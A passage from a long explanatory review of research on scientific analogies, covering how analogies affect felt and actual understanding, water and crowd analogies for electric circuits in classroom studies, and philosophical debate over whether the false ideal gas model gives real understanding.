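If the missing mapping is the problem, adding it should help. One text in the geology project explains why the ridges where the sea floor spreads apart run in a zigzag by having readers imagine pulling apart a pizza cut into squares. The pizza tears wherever it is weakest instead of in a straight line, and so does the earth's crust. LaDue and Rhoades report that enriched analogies, with two or more correspondences between source and target, improved understanding and that adding images didn't help. On their poster, however, Wiley and colleagues credit the improvement to elaboration together with images. In both summaries, a fuller analogy can teach something where a passing comparison does not.

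One text in the 2018 experiments by Wiley and colleagues explains that air moves from high to low pressure. Pressure over the Pacific near the equator is usually higher in the east, so the trade winds blow westward and drag warm surface water with them. In the version with an analogy, readers imagine letting air out of a balloon with a sheet of paper hanging in front of the opening. The air inside the balloon corresponds to the high pressure in the east, the air outside to the low pressure in the west, and the paper to the surface water.

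One test question is where a bulge of warm water will form. The answer, "in areas of low air pressure", isn't stated in any single sentence of the text. But a reader who has pictured the balloon knows that air flows toward low pressure and pushes the paper the same way, and can infer that the water piles up where the pressure is low.

Analogies like this one did not help the 83 students in Wiley and colleagues' first experiment. For the second, the researchers integrated the analogies into the explanations and changed some of the topics. The analogies then helped the 98 students who took part, and the average score rose from 2.24 to 2.6 out of five.

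But even a detailed mapping can fail. In 2015 Allison Jaeger and Jennifer Wiley, who also worked on the later experiments, compared the greenhouse effect to a car parked in the sun with its windows rolled up or down. Readers of the analogy scored lower than readers of the plain text and were more overconfident, mostly because of their lower scores. Their judgments of their own understanding did not generally rise, though the paper's title says that an analogy "can cause the illusion of comprehension", which suggests that they did. Wiley and colleagues later suggested that some readers judge how well they understand the heat in the car instead of the climate.

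The most encouraging result comes from Paris and Glynn (2004), who gave trainee teachers texts on topics such as animal cells and electric circuits. Some of the texts used elaborate analogies, which returned several times to the same comparison, such as one between a cell and a factory. Readers of these texts had a stronger sense of understanding the topic than readers of texts with a single comparison or none. They also remembered more, drew more correct inferences and judged their own performance more accurately.

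Wiley and colleagues describe an experiment with a text about El Niño in which students with weak spatial skills understood more when an analogy ran through the text, while students with strong spatial skills did better without one. Perhaps the second group could already picture the winds and water. Other researchers have suggested that analogies may also hold back people who know a lot about the subject, by steering them toward a simpler picture than they would otherwise have formed.

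Some of the successes may have another cause. Meinsma, Reijnierse and Cramer (2026), in *Like a coin spinning in the air*, point out that researchers have usually added the analogy to a plain explanation, so readers who get the analogy read two explanations instead of one. The balloon passage, for example, repeats twice that air moves from higher to lower pressure, and one of the test questions asks for exactly that rule. Readers might have learned as much from a second plain paragraph.

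### Knowing which text to read again

An analogy can also mislead people about which topics they have understood, even if it doesn't change their average prediction. Wiley and colleagues compared students who based their predictions on superficial cues with those who based them on their grasp of the process, for instance by trying to explain the main ideas to themselves. The table gives each group's average relative accuracy, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

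| Basis for predictions | Without analogies | With analogies |
|---|---|---|
| Superficial cues, first experiment | .20 | −.13 |
| Superficial cues, second experiment | .19 | −.12 |
| Grasp of the process, first experiment | .19 | .36 |
| Grasp of the process, second experiment | .21 | .35 |

In both experiments, readers who relied on superficial cues judged less accurately than the other group when the texts had analogies. In the second experiment, they also judged significantly less accurately with analogies than without them, even though the analogies had improved scores.

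Suppose a student enjoys a comparison of the eye to a camera but is bored by one of blood vessels to a city's plumbing. She may raise her prediction for the text on vision and lower it for the text on circulation, although neither comparison affected how much she learned. Her average prediction stays the same, but her ranking of the texts becomes less accurate. This would explain why the researchers found an effect on relative accuracy but not on the size of the predictions.

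The negative correlations in the table are small and could easily be zero, given their margins of error. The safest conclusion is that these students couldn't tell which texts they had understood. Each group also had only 14 to 33 students, and which group a student was in depended on how they made their judgments.

A third experiment therefore assigned the cues at random. All 100 students read texts with analogies. The researchers told half of them to think about how easy, interesting, familiar and memorable each text was. They told the other half to consider whether they could answer questions about how and why the process works, or explain it to a friend. Relative accuracy was .06 in the first group and .34 in the second. With a different kind of correlation, the gap was smaller, .07 against .18, and not significant. The second set of cues takes little effort to use, but because nobody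 read plain texts, the experiment can't show whether those cues are especially useful for analogies or would help with any text.

### Greenhouses, blankets and a quantum computer

Most people meet scientific metaphors in news articles and online, rather than in textbooks, whose readers expect a test. Gudrun Reijnierse, who also worked on the coin experiment, had earlier studied environmental metaphors with two other colleagues. In their experiment, published in 2025, 510 British adults read short entries made to look like Wikipedia articles about the greenhouse effect, the carbon footprint or greenwashing. Each entry had three versions of about the same length. The first was plain. The second developed the metaphor in the topic's name, for example by comparing the greenhouse effect to a garden greenhouse. The third mixed metaphors, comparing greenhouse gases first to a blanket and then to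 an orchestra.

| Version | Felt understanding (out of 7) | Test score (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.02 | 3.30 |
| One consistent metaphor | 5.44 | 3.08 |
| Mixed metaphors | 5.18 | 3.05 |

The consistent metaphor raised people's judgments of their own understanding by about 0.4 standard deviations. They scored slightly lower than people who read the plain version, but the difference was not significant. This is one of the clearest cases of an analogy increasing felt understanding without increasing actual understanding, and the sample was fairly large.

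However, the test was shallow. It asked people to fill in blanks, such as the word "warming" in a sentence about what happens to the atmosphere when greenhouse gases absorb heat. Many adults could do that without reading the entry. Roughly half of each entry changed between versions, so the plain version may also have been closer to the wording of the questions. The participants already knew a fair amount about sustainability, so they had little to learn from the greenhouse analogy.

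Meinsma and colleagues studied explanations of quantum technology, a subject that hardly anybody understands. They showed 1,167 people, representative of the Dutch population, a news article about plans for a new quantum computer in the Netherlands. A third of them read only the article. The others also read a paragraph of 73 to 80 words on one of two ideas behind the technology. *Superposition* means that a particle can be in several states at once until a measurement leaves it in only one. *Entanglement* is a connection between particles in which measuring one affects the other, however far apart they are. Half of these paragraphs were plain, and half used a metaphor, either a coin spinning in the air or a pair of dice.

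| Extra paragraph | Felt understanding of the article (out of 7) | Score on the quantum idea (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.58 | 0.19 |
| Plain | 4.26 | 0.62 |
| Metaphor | 4.29 | 0.49 |

The metaphors and the plain paragraphs both raised people's scores, and both made people feel that they understood the article less well. The metaphors were no better on either measure. People learned slightly less from them than from the plain paragraphs, but the difference was not significant.

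The drop in felt understanding is easy to misread because people rated their understanding of the whole article but wrote down only what they knew about superposition or entanglement. An article about where somebody plans to build a computer is easier to follow than one that also explains entanglement. So the people who read no explanation weren't necessarily overconfident, since they could understand their article without learning any quantum physics from it.

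Few of the other participants learned much either, since even the best group averaged 0.62 points out of 4. Only 13% of those who had read a metaphor used it in their answers. The metaphors may have been poor. Meinsma and colleagues had asked 22 Dutch experts to judge metaphors written by ChatGPT, and the winning one for superposition, a coin, scored only 4.13 out of 7 for accuracy. A spinning coin is never heads and tails at once, so readers have to imagine an impossible coin to understand superposition.

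People who felt they understood the article were also more positive about quantum technology, and their attitudes were more strongly related to this feeling than to their test scores. Meinsma and colleagues conclude that journalists should include the explanation, preferably in plain language, if they want readers to understand the physics, but leave it out if they want readers to feel that they have understood.

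### Carbon dioxide in a bathtub

Analogies do better when the target has one simple relation that people tend to overlook. Gentner and Smith (2012) describe a comparison that John Sterman and his colleagues at MIT use, in which the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is like the water in a bathtub. Emissions are the water coming from the tap, and the oceans and plants that absorb carbon dioxide are the drain. The level changes by the difference between the two:

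change in carbon dioxide = emissions − absorption

Suppose people emit 10 units a year and nature absorbs 5. If emissions stay at 10, the level in the atmosphere will keep rising by 5 units a year, just as a bathtub keeps filling while the tap runs faster than the drain. Somebody who forgets about absorption may expect the level to stop rising. To hold it steady while nature still absorbs 5, emissions would have to fall to 5. People already know how this works in a bathtub, so they only need to see that it applies to the atmosphere.

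In *Comparing the atmosphere to a bathtub*, Guy, Kashima and colleagues (2013) asked students, and then members of the Australian public, to work out how far emissions must fall for atmospheric carbon dioxide to level off. Those who had read the bathtub analogy came closer to the right answer, though most still didn't get it exactly right. Presenting the emission rates in a graph reduced the benefit. Among the public, there was weak evidence that the analogy mostly helped people who had finished high school.

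This is better evidence of actual understanding than a fill-in-the-blank test, because people had to use the relation to work out an answer. But Guy and colleagues measured only performance and how strongly people wanted to act on climate change. They didn't ask people how well they thought they understood accumulation, so the results don't show how the bathtub analogy affected felt understanding.

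Gonzalez and Wong, in *Understanding stocks and flows through analogy*, found that people made fewer mistakes about accumulation after comparing problems whose quantities behaved the same way. How much this helped depended on whether the problems also looked alike on the surface.

### Why the results differ

The experiments that compared judgments or scores directly differ in what the analogy added and what it replaced:

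| Text | Analogy | Judgments | Test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single geology sentences | Simple, added | Higher | No test |
| Geology passages | Simple, added | Unchanged in 2025, higher in 2026 | No better, sometimes worse |
| Greenhouse effect | Parked car, added | Unchanged | Lower |
| Six science topics | Detailed, spread through the text | Unchanged | Higher |
| Cells, circuits and similar topics | Elaborate and repeated | Higher | Higher |
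| Environmental entries | Consistent metaphor in place of plain sentences | Higher | Unchanged |
| Quantum computer | Metaphor in place of a plain explanation | Unchanged | Unchanged |

A mapping seems to be necessary for learning in most of these cases, but the parked-car analogy shows that it isn't sufficient. Its placement may also matter. Wiley and colleagues' analogies improved scores only after the researchers moved them next to the parts of the explanation they were meant to clarify. Their second set of topics included global warming, with a parked car as the analogy. But they changed several things at once, so we can't be sure that the move helped.

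Metaphors did not raise scores in either of the two experiments that used them in place of plain sentences. This suggests that some of the gains in other experiments may have come from extra explanation. The evidence isn't decisive, because one experiment tested people on things many of them already knew, and the other on things almost nobody learned. A fairer test would add a second plain explanation, as long as the analogy, to the comparison text.

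Analogies probably affect judgments more when they take up more of the text. In the single sentences, the analogy was a large part of what students were judging. In the environmental entries, about half the text changed with the metaphor. In the long geology passages, the analogies added only about 64 words to roughly 1,000, and students could tell from the many difficult parts that they didn't understand everything. If length does matter in this way, the risk of a false sense of understanding is greatest in short pieces, such as a headline or a one-line comparison, because readers have little else to judge their understanding by.

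The type of test also matters. The two largest experiments had the shallowest tests, while the ones that tested inferences had small samples and short tests. On a five-question test with four options per question, guessing every answer gives an average score of 1.25, and Wiley and colleagues' students averaged between about 2 and 2.6. Scores this low make it hard to detect a benefit from an analogy. Nearly all the participants in these smaller experiments were psychology students at a single university, so a geology class might respond differently.

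Most of these tests also covered the whole topic rather than the relation the analogy conveys. Comparing a glacier to honey, for example, should help readers predict that ice spreads outward when it piles up, but mislead them about whether a glacier can crack, since honey doesn't. Readers who reason from the comparison should do better than others on the question about spreading and worse on the one about cracking, while readers who merely find honey familiar should do no better or worse on either. Researchers can't distinguish these two kinds of reader by an average score on five questions about glaciers.

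## Water or crowds: two analogies for electricity

People liken electric circuits both to water flowing through pipes and to crowds moving through passages. Gentner and Gentner used these two analogies to test whether people reason from an analogy or only borrow its words. Each analogy makes different questions easy, so if people reason from them, those who think of water should do well on different questions than those who think of crowds.

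### Water in pipes and mice in corridors

The simplest circuit is a loop of wire with a battery and a resistor, which is a part that impedes the current, such as a lamp. Current is the amount of electricity that passes a point each second, in amperes. Voltage is how hard the battery pushes, in volts, and resistance is how strongly the resistor impedes the current, in ohms. Ohm's law connects the three:

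current = voltage / resistance

Beginners often confuse current with voltage. One of the people Gentner and Gentner interviewed described volts as "the strength of the current available to you in an outlet". Both analogies can help, because water pressure is different from the amount of water that flows, and the pushing in a crowd is different from the number of people who get through.

In the version of the crowd analogy that Gentner and Gentner taught, mice run through a race course while a loudspeaker shouts encouragement:

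| Electric circuit | Water | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Electrons | Water | Mice |
| Wire | Pipe | Wide corridor |
| Battery | Reservoir or pump | Loudspeaker |
| Resistor | Narrow section of pipe | Gate in a barrier |
| Voltage | Water pressure | How hard the mice push |
| Current | Water passing per second | Mice passing per second |
| Resistance | Narrowness of the pipe | Narrowness of the gate |

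With either analogy, people can work out that more push gives more current and more resistance gives less. Neither fits exactly, because a resistor typically has a million times the resistance of the wire, while the pipe is only about 100 times as wide as its narrow section and the corridor about 10 times as wide as the gate.

Water is the usual analogy in teaching, but people also think of crowds without prompting. One person compared a resistor to a highway with a closed lane, where cars slow down. *Analogy for Drude’s free electron model to promote students’ understanding* (de Almeida, Salvador and Costa, 2014) suggests that schools compare the electrons in a metal to children playing in a school yard with a lake in the middle.

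### Four circuits

Suppose a circuit has a 6-volt battery and a 3-ohm resistor. The current is 6/3 = 2 amperes. We can add a second battery or a second resistor, identical to the first, and we can connect it in series (one after the other on the same path) or in parallel (side by side on separate branches). That gives four new circuits:

| Circuit | Calculation | Current | Analogy that makes the answer easy |
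|---|---|---|---|
| Two resistors in series | 6 / (3 + 3) | 1 ampere | Both |
| Two resistors in parallel | 6/3 + 6/3 | 4 amperes | Crowd |
| Two batteries in series | (6 + 6) / 3 | 4 amperes | Both |
| Two batteries in parallel | 6/3 | 2 amperes | Water, with reservoirs |

A beginner who only knows that batteries increase the current and resistors reduce it will correctly predict the effect of adding a second battery or resistor in series, but not in parallel. A second resistor in parallel doubles the total current, and a second battery in parallel leaves it unchanged.

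Reservoirs make the batteries easier to understand. The pressure at the bottom of a reservoir depends on the height of the water. If you stack one reservoir on top of another, the height doubles, and so do the pressure and the flow. If you put them side by side, the height stays the same, so the water flows no faster, though it lasts longer. In the crowd analogy, the effect of a second loudspeaker is hard to predict. Two loudspeakers might make the mice push harder wherever the loudspeakers are placed.

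Resistors are easier to understand as gates. Mice that have to pass through two gates in a row get through more slowly, but two gates side by side let twice as many mice through at once. The water analogy gives the same answer if you apply it correctly, since two narrow pipes side by side carry twice as much water as one at the same pressure. But people tend to see two obstacles instead of two openings, and conclude that less water will flow.

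One woman made this mistake in an interview. Thinking of water, she said the divided pipe "just functions as one big pipe of some obscure description" and predicted less current. The experimenter then suggested a crowd, and she soon worked out that two gates would let twice as many people through. Her interview illustrates how an analogy can change a conclusion, but she may also have inferred from the suggestion that her first answer was wrong.

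The gates also explain why a lamp on a power strip doesn't get dimmer when somebody plugs in a second one. Many students still can't explain this after finishing tenth grade, according to the science news service idw. The lamps are in parallel, so each has its own gate, and the second takes no current away from the first.

### People who already had an analogy

For their first experiment, Gentner and Gentner gave booklets to 36 high school and college students who knew little physics. The students saw the simple circuit and then the four new ones, and circled whether the current and voltage in each new circuit would be greater than, equal to or less than those in the simple circuit. They were asked only afterwards whether they had thought of a flowing fluid, moving objects or something else while working on each problem. They also answered questions about reservoirs.

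The analysis covered 15 of the 36 participants. Seven had thought of a fluid on all four problems and answered two questions about water correctly, and eight had thought of moving objects on all four. As predicted, the water group did better on batteries than on resistors. The reverse was true of the crowd group, particularly when the resistors were in parallel.

This pattern, an interaction between the analogy and the type of component, falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level, although Gentner and Gentner report it as significant. They give F(1,13) = 4.53, but the cutoff for a sample of this size is about 4.67. The *p*-value is about .053, which hardly differs from .05, but neither value is strong evidence.

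The selection of participants is a bigger problem. *Generative Analogies as Mental Models* (Gentner, 1981), an earlier report of what appears to be the same experiment, has nine people in the water group and seven in the crowd group. With groups this small, adding or removing one or two people could change the result. The students also chose their own analogies, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Because they named their analogy after answering, some may have chosen the one that best fitted their answers.

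Still, people who only borrowed words probably wouldn't produce this pattern. They couldn't infer from the word "flow" alone that a second battery in parallel leaves the current unchanged. Gentner argues that the conclusions people draw from an analogy may be right or wrong, but that we can predict them from the relations in the source. A teacher who uses the water analogy can therefore expect students to have trouble with parallel resistors and prepare for it.

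### Teaching the analogies

In the second experiment, Gentner and Gentner taught people an analogy instead of letting them use their own. The 18 participants were high school and beginning college students from the Boston area who knew little or nothing about electronics. They read about Ohm's law and one of three analogies. Seven read about the mice, six about water with a pump, and five about water with a reservoir. The groups were unequal because of an experimenter's mistake. Everyone first had to use Ohm's law to solve at least four of five simple problems.

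The participants then compared each of the four new circuits with the simple one, as in the first experiment, and marked the current and voltage on scales. Gentner and Gentner expected the crowd group to do best on parallel resistors and the reservoir group to do best on batteries. The table shows the percentage of answers they counted as correct.

| Answer | Crowd | Pump | Reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|
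| Parallel resistors: current is greater or equal (comparison) | 93% | 58% | 70% |
| Parallel resistors: current is greater (scales) | 71% | 50% | 40% |
| Parallel batteries: voltage is equal (comparison) | 64% | 33% | 40% |
| Parallel batteries: voltage is equal (scales) | 86% | 33% | 20% |

The results supported the first prediction fairly well. In the first row, the crowd group did significantly better than the two water groups combined. It was also better at recognizing that parallel resistors leave the voltage unchanged, with 86% correct in the comparison task, against 42% for the pump group and 50% for the reservoir group.

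But the first row counts "equal" as correct, although the right answer is "greater". On the stricter measure in the second row, five of seven people in the crowd group were right, against five of eleven in the water groups, and that difference wasn't significant. The 93% also seems to be 13 of 14 answers, two from each person. The significance test treats all the answers as independent, but two answers from the same person aren't, so the evidence looks stronger than it is.

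The second prediction failed. The reservoir group was no better than the others on parallel batteries, and on the scales the crowd group was significantly better than both water groups. The reservoir group also had trouble with two resistors in series, which should be easy with any of the analogies. In the comparison task, only 10% of the reservoir group's answers were that the current would be lower, compared with 58% of the pump group's.

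Gentner and Gentner's explanation is that the participants didn't understand reservoirs either. The researchers had asked everyone how combinations of reservoirs, pumps or loudspeakers would affect the flow of water or mice. The reservoir group got 35% right, the pump group 42% and the crowd group 32%. If participants chose between "greater", "equal" and "less", as they did for the circuits, they would have got about 33% right by guessing. Someone who doesn't know that two reservoirs side by side give the same pressure as one can't use reservoirs to work out what two batteries do.

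This is a convincing explanation for the reservoir group, and it fits the first experiment, which left out people who thought of water but didn't understand it. But the crowd group knew no more about loudspeakers and still did best on parallel batteries, so those correct answers probably didn't come from the analogy. The crowd group may have had stronger students or a clearer text, which would also explain some of its success with resistors.

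The second experiment is weak evidence that the crowd analogy teaches people about resistors, because each group had only five to seven people. One person in the reservoir group accounts for 20 percentage points on the scales. The experiment is better evidence that people may know less about a source than a teacher assumes. All three groups did badly on those questions, and Gentner and Gentner found the same confusion in later interviews with college-educated people.

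They also suspect that some participants never adopted the analogy, since a one-page description may not replace the ideas people already have about electricity. In *Mental models of electricity* (Borges, 1999), interviewers asked Brazilian students, teachers, engineers and people who work with electricity to predict what a circuit would do, watch what happened and explain it. The interviews revealed four models of current, which people may move through as they learn more. Experts may end up with neither water nor crowds, since *Images of electricity* reports that many of them think of current in terms of fields, which extend through space, rather than moving particles.

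### Do lamps use up current?

The same current flows out of a lamp as flows in, though many people believe the lamp uses some of it up. In the circuit with the 6-volt battery, 2 amperes flow into the resistor and 2 amperes flow out. The battery loses energy at a rate of 6 × 2 = 12 watts, and the resistor gives off that energy as heat or light.

The water analogy should correct this belief, because a narrow section of pipe doesn't destroy any water. But many of the people Gentner and Gentner interviewed thought that water flows strongly near its source, weakens along the pipe and drops sharply at a narrow section. They thought the same about electricity. In the second experiment, none of the crowd or pump group's answers on the scales indicated that the current is the same everywhere in a series circuit, and only 40% of the reservoir group's did. If people have the same wrong belief about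 water and electricity, the water analogy will seem to confirm it.

Children have this trouble too. Some think of electricity in a lamp as firewood in a campfire, and expect one wire to be enough to deliver it. *Der Stellenwert von Analogien für den Erwerb naturwissenschaftlicher Erkenntnisse* (Haider, 2010), an early study of primary schools, found that pupils who worked with physical models understood the flow of current better than pupils who did not. Mechanical models worked best. Water models helped less, and using them alongside mechanical ones weakened the benefit. But the regular class teachers gave the lessons, and the control group's teachers had no prescribed lesson plan, so the models may not have caused the whole difference.

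In a later study, *Auswirkungen von Analogiemodellen auf den Aufbau konzeptuellen Wissens im Sachunterricht der Grundschule* (Haider and Fölling-Albers, 2020), 254 third-graders had seven lessons on electricity, most of them 90 minutes long and all given by the same trained teacher. One group worked with two bottles of water at different levels, joined by hoses that led past a water wheel. Another turned a crank that drove a small propeller through a rubber belt. The third experimented with circuits but used no analogy. All three groups learned that current flows in a circle and that lamps don't use it up.

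In one question, a toy helicopter's propeller slows and stops, and pupils choose whether the motor has used up the battery's electrons, current or energy. The table gives average scores, out of 2, for questions of this kind.

| Group | Before the lessons | Soon after | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.40 |
| Belt | 0.97 | 1.87 | 1.64 |
| No analogy | 0.96 | 1.78 | 1.53 |

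All three groups learned a lot, while another group of 87 pupils who had not yet had the lessons did not improve. Taken together, the two groups with analogies gained no more than the group without one. The analogies also did not help with questions about which way the current flows. This may be partly because most pupils scored close to the maximum after the lessons, which left little room for an analogy to help.

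Six months later, the belt group had kept significantly more of its gain than the water group, and the group without an analogy was in between. Haider and Fölling-Albers had predicted that the belt would work better on this topic. Pupils can see that the belt stays in one piece, and they can feel the energy they put into the crank. Water has the disadvantage that people talk about using it up at home, as they do with electricity. The belt's advantage was small, though, and the study had only 16 classes, so one or two unusual classes could have produced it.

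### Air in a bicycle tire

If pupils don't understand water pressure, teachers could compare electricity to something they do understand. Burde and Wilhelm (2017), in *Ergebnisse einer empirischen Studie zum Elektronengasmodell*, chose air. Most pupils have pumped up a bicycle tire or an air mattress and know that the air inside pushes outward and escapes through any opening. They can also picture more air being squeezed into the same space as the cause of the pressure, whereas water looks the same under high and low pressure.

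The lessons start with air flowing from high pressure to low. Pupils then learn about resistance by blowing through a scarf or a sleeve and noticing that blowing gets harder when they fold the cloth. In the circuit, the battery acts as a pump that moves electrons out of the wire on one side and into the wire on the other. The crowded electrons repel each other and produce an "electric pressure". Voltage is the difference in this pressure between two points, and it drives the current through the lamp. This picture is a deliberate simplification, because the real differences in electron density are mostly on the surfaces of the wires and at the boundaries of the resistor.

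Burde and Wilhelm tested these lessons with 790 pupils in seventh and eighth grade in the Frankfurt area during the 2015–16 school year. Nineteen classes (433 pupils) had the new lessons, and 17 classes (357 pupils) had traditional ones. Both groups spent about 24 lessons on the topic. The test had 26 questions, and pupils had to choose both the right answer and the right reason to get a point.

| | Before | After | Gain |
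|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional lessons | 5.1 | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Air-pressure lessons | 6.3 | 13.0 | 6.7 |

The pupils with the new lessons started ahead. To correct for this, Burde and Wilhelm removed the weakest pupils from the traditional classes and the strongest from the new ones until both groups averaged 5.6 on the first test. Pupils with the new lessons still gained 7.0 points, compared with 3.2 for those with the traditional ones. After the new lessons, eight of eleven common misconceptions were significantly rarer, and fewer pupils believed that lamps use up current.

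Burde and Wilhelm (2020), in *Teaching electric circuits with a focus on potential differences*, reported an effect of 0.94 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil in the new classes did better than about 83% of those in the traditional ones. But pupils in the new classes still got only half of the questions right.

This is a large effect in real classrooms, but we can't attribute all of it to the analogy. The new curriculum also taught voltage before current, used colors to mark the electric pressure in circuit diagrams, and came with its own exercises. Researchers did not assign pupils to the lessons at random. Pupils in the same class also share a teacher and influence each other, so 790 pupils in 36 classes provide less information than 790 independent pupils would. Burde and Wilhelm acknowledge that their first analysis ignored this and overstated its certainty,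 though they expect such a large difference to remain in an analysis that accounts for it. To isolate the analogy's effect, researchers would have to teach the same curriculum with air in some classes and water in others.

Leibfarth, Trautwein and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in a small interview study, *Interviewstudie zu Modellen einfacher Stromkreise*. They taught seven pupils with the air-pressure analogy, in which the electrons behave like a gas, and seven with a waterfall analogy, in which a large screw lifts water that then falls over a wheel. After each explanation, the interviewer asked the pupils whether it made sense, had them put it in their own words and gave them problems to solve. The pupils answered questions about the analogy first and about electric circuits later.

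Most pupils accepted both sets of explanations, but their mistakes differed between the analogies. Nearly all of those with the waterfall knew that as much water leaves the wheel as reaches it, and several gave some version of the reason that "it is always a circuit". Most of those with the electron gas thought the current was greater before the lamp than after it. They may have confused the current with the electric pressure, which does drop across the lamp.

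The waterfall analogy caused more trouble with two lamps in parallel. Several pupils assumed that the screw always delivers the same amount of water, as a spring does, and that two wheels have to share it. If a battery worked this way, it would always supply 2 amperes, and adding a second lamp would leave only 1 ampere for each. In fact, each lamp gets 2 amperes, and the battery supplies 4.

The pupils understood the waterfall better than the electron gas, but had more difficulty applying it to circuits. Leibfarth and colleagues suggest that the waterfall is easier to understand because water wheels are more familiar than electrical parts, while the electron gas is easier to apply because its explanations use the names and symbols of the circuit. They warn that 14 pupils are too few to generalize from. But the interviews suggest that a pupil can accept the waterfall and still expect the first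 lamp on a power strip to dim when somebody plugs in a second.

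## The ideal gas: can a false model give real understanding?

People who think of electric current as water can draw some correct conclusions about circuits, even though current isn't water. Physicists also rely on pictures they know to be false. In the *ideal gas*, for example, molecules take up no space and exert no forces on each other. A deliberate falsehood like this is called an *idealization*. Philosophers generally accept that the model helps scientists, but since at least 2004 they have disagreed about whether its false assumptions add to anyone's understanding of real gases or only make the calculations easier.

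### Half a liter of carbon dioxide

The ideal gas law relates four measurable quantities:

PV = nRT

Here P is the pressure in atmospheres, V is the volume in liters, and T is the temperature in kelvin, which counts up from absolute zero. The amount of gas, n, is in moles, and one mole is about 6 × 10²³ molecules. R is a constant, about 0.08206 in these units. Suppose we put one mole of carbon dioxide (44 grams) into a half-liter bottle at 300 K, the temperature of a warm room. The law gives:

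P = 1 × 0.08206 × 300 / 0.5 ≈ 49 atmospheres

The van der Waals equation corrects two of the model's falsehoods:

P = nRT / (V − nb) − a(n/V)²

The constant b accounts for the space the molecules take up, which leaves them less room to move in and raises the pressure. The constant a accounts for their attraction to each other, which holds them back as they approach the wall and lowers the pressure. For carbon dioxide, b is about 0.0427 and a is about 3.59, so:

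P = (0.08206 × 300) / (0.5 − 0.0427) − 3.59 / 0.5² ≈ 53.83 − 14.36 ≈ 39.5 atmospheres

The ideal gas law gives a pressure about 25% higher here than the van der Waals equation, which is also an approximation but a much closer one.

If we let the same gas expand to 25 liters, its pressure falls to just under one atmosphere, and the two equations differ by only 0.4%. The molecules are now so far apart that their size and attraction hardly matter. The table shows how much the pressure would change if we did various things to the gas.

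| What if we ... | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals, starting at 25 liters | Van der Waals, starting at half a liter |
|---|---|---|---|
| halve the volume? | +100% | +99% | +55% |
| heat it from 300 K to 330 K? | +10% | +10% | +14% |
| replace it with a mole of helium? | No change | +0.5% | +31% |

Ylikoski describes understanding as knowledge of how things depend on each other, which people show by answering "what if" questions like these. By that standard, someone who knows only the ideal gas law understands the pressure of a thin gas quite well. In the half-liter bottle, they will correctly predict the direction in which squeezing or heating the gas changes its pressure, but get the amount wrong. They will also expect replacing the gas with helium to make no difference, when it would raise the pressure by nearly a third.

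### Where the false assumption comes in

The ideal gas law contains no claim about molecules. As Doyle, Egan and colleagues point out in *Non-Factive Understanding*, the false assumption belongs to the theory that physicists use to explain the law. A simplified version of the explanation goes like this. The number of places where one molecule can be is proportional to the volume of the container. If the molecules don't affect each other, each of them can be anywhere, wherever the others are. The number of possible arrangements of N molecules is then proportional to V multiplied by itself N times, or Vᴺ. The pressure depends on how quickly the logarithm of this number grows as the container gets bigger:

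P = kT × d(N ln V)/dV = NkT/V

The constant k converts temperature into energy, and Nk equals nR, so this is the ideal gas law. If the molecules affect each other, we can no longer multiply their possibilities together, and the calculation becomes far more complicated.

Understanding is *factive* if only truths can provide it. On the strictest version of this view, the explanation above gives no understanding as long as it includes a false assumption. Doyle and colleagues describe a weaker version, *quasi-factivism*, on which a falsehood can give some understanding, but dropping it or replacing it with something more accurate would always improve our understanding. *Non-factivism* is the view that in at least one case, neither change would improve it.

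A defender of a truth requirement could say that the assumption that gas molecules don't interact is approximately true, just as "it is three o'clock" is approximately true at 3:01. Doyle and colleagues reply that more than a few molecules in a gas interact, and that some interaction is necessary for the gas to settle into a state with a definite temperature and pressure. So the assumption is false as a description of what molecules do, though at 25 liters ignoring their interactions changes the calculated pressure very little.

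### Showing what matters and what doesn't

The philosopher Catherine Elgin rejects the truth requirement. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022), she argues that some falsehoods help us understand because they *exemplify* real features of the world, as a paint sample exemplifies a color. Nobody uses the sample's size and shape to learn about the wall. Likewise, the ideal gas law exemplifies how pressure, volume and temperature are related, and its users know to ignore the assumption that molecules are points.

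Elgin applies the same idea to analogies. When the physicist James Clerk Maxwell was working out how electric and magnetic forces spread, he pictured a medium full of vortices separated by small "idle wheels". He did not believe the wheels existed, but he used them to carry over relations from mechanics to electromagnetism. On this account, water in a pipe can give real understanding of a circuit because it exemplifies how the flow depends on the push and the obstruction.

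But the water analogy doesn't show which of its features to ignore. Water pours out of a cut pipe, so a beginner could reasonably expect electricity to leak out of a cut wire, when cutting the wire normally stops the current. Elgin accepts that people can misread models. Diagrams of the earth's orbit usually show a long, thin ellipse, and readers interpret them correctly only if they know that the real orbit is almost a circle.

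Michael Strevens, a philosopher at New York University, argues in *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization* that idealizations both simplify calculations and show what makes no difference to what we want to explain. In the simplest cases, scientists start in principle from a fully accurate model and set some quantity to zero. Setting the size of the molecules to zero is a way of saying that collisions between molecules play no part in explaining why the pressure of a thin gas doubles when its volume halves.

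Other idealizations treat a finite quantity as infinite. Biologists often assume an infinitely large population, which removes the effect of chance on which genes get passed on. Strevens uses the gene for sickle-cell anemia as an example. Two copies cause a severe disease, but one protects against malaria, so the gene persists where malaria is common. Chance plays no role in this explanation. But in a population of ten, a few lucky or unlucky individuals could change how common the gene is, and a model that leaves out chance could be badly wrong.

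For carbon dioxide at 25 liters, Strevens's account works well. In the half-liter bottle, the forces between molecules matter, since their attraction alone lowers the pressure by more than 14 atmospheres. These forces can matter even when the law gives the right answer. If we heat the bottle to 1,000 K, the ideal gas law gives 164 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation gives 165, because the molecules' size adds about 15 atmospheres and their attraction removes about 14. The van der Waals equation is only rough at this temperature, but real gases do have a temperature at which the two effects nearly cancel. This is a problem for Elgin too, who thinks that when the law's results hold up, we have reason to believe that attraction plays no significant role.

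The water analogy fits Strevens's account only in part. It leaves out the magnetic field around a wire, which doesn't affect how brightly two lamps on a power strip shine. But nobody derives the analogy by setting something to zero in an accurate model of a circuit. The analogy also adds features that circuits lack, such as leaking. Elgin's account covers added features, such as Maxwell's wheels, but users still have to work out which ones to ignore.

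### Seeing consequences without calculating

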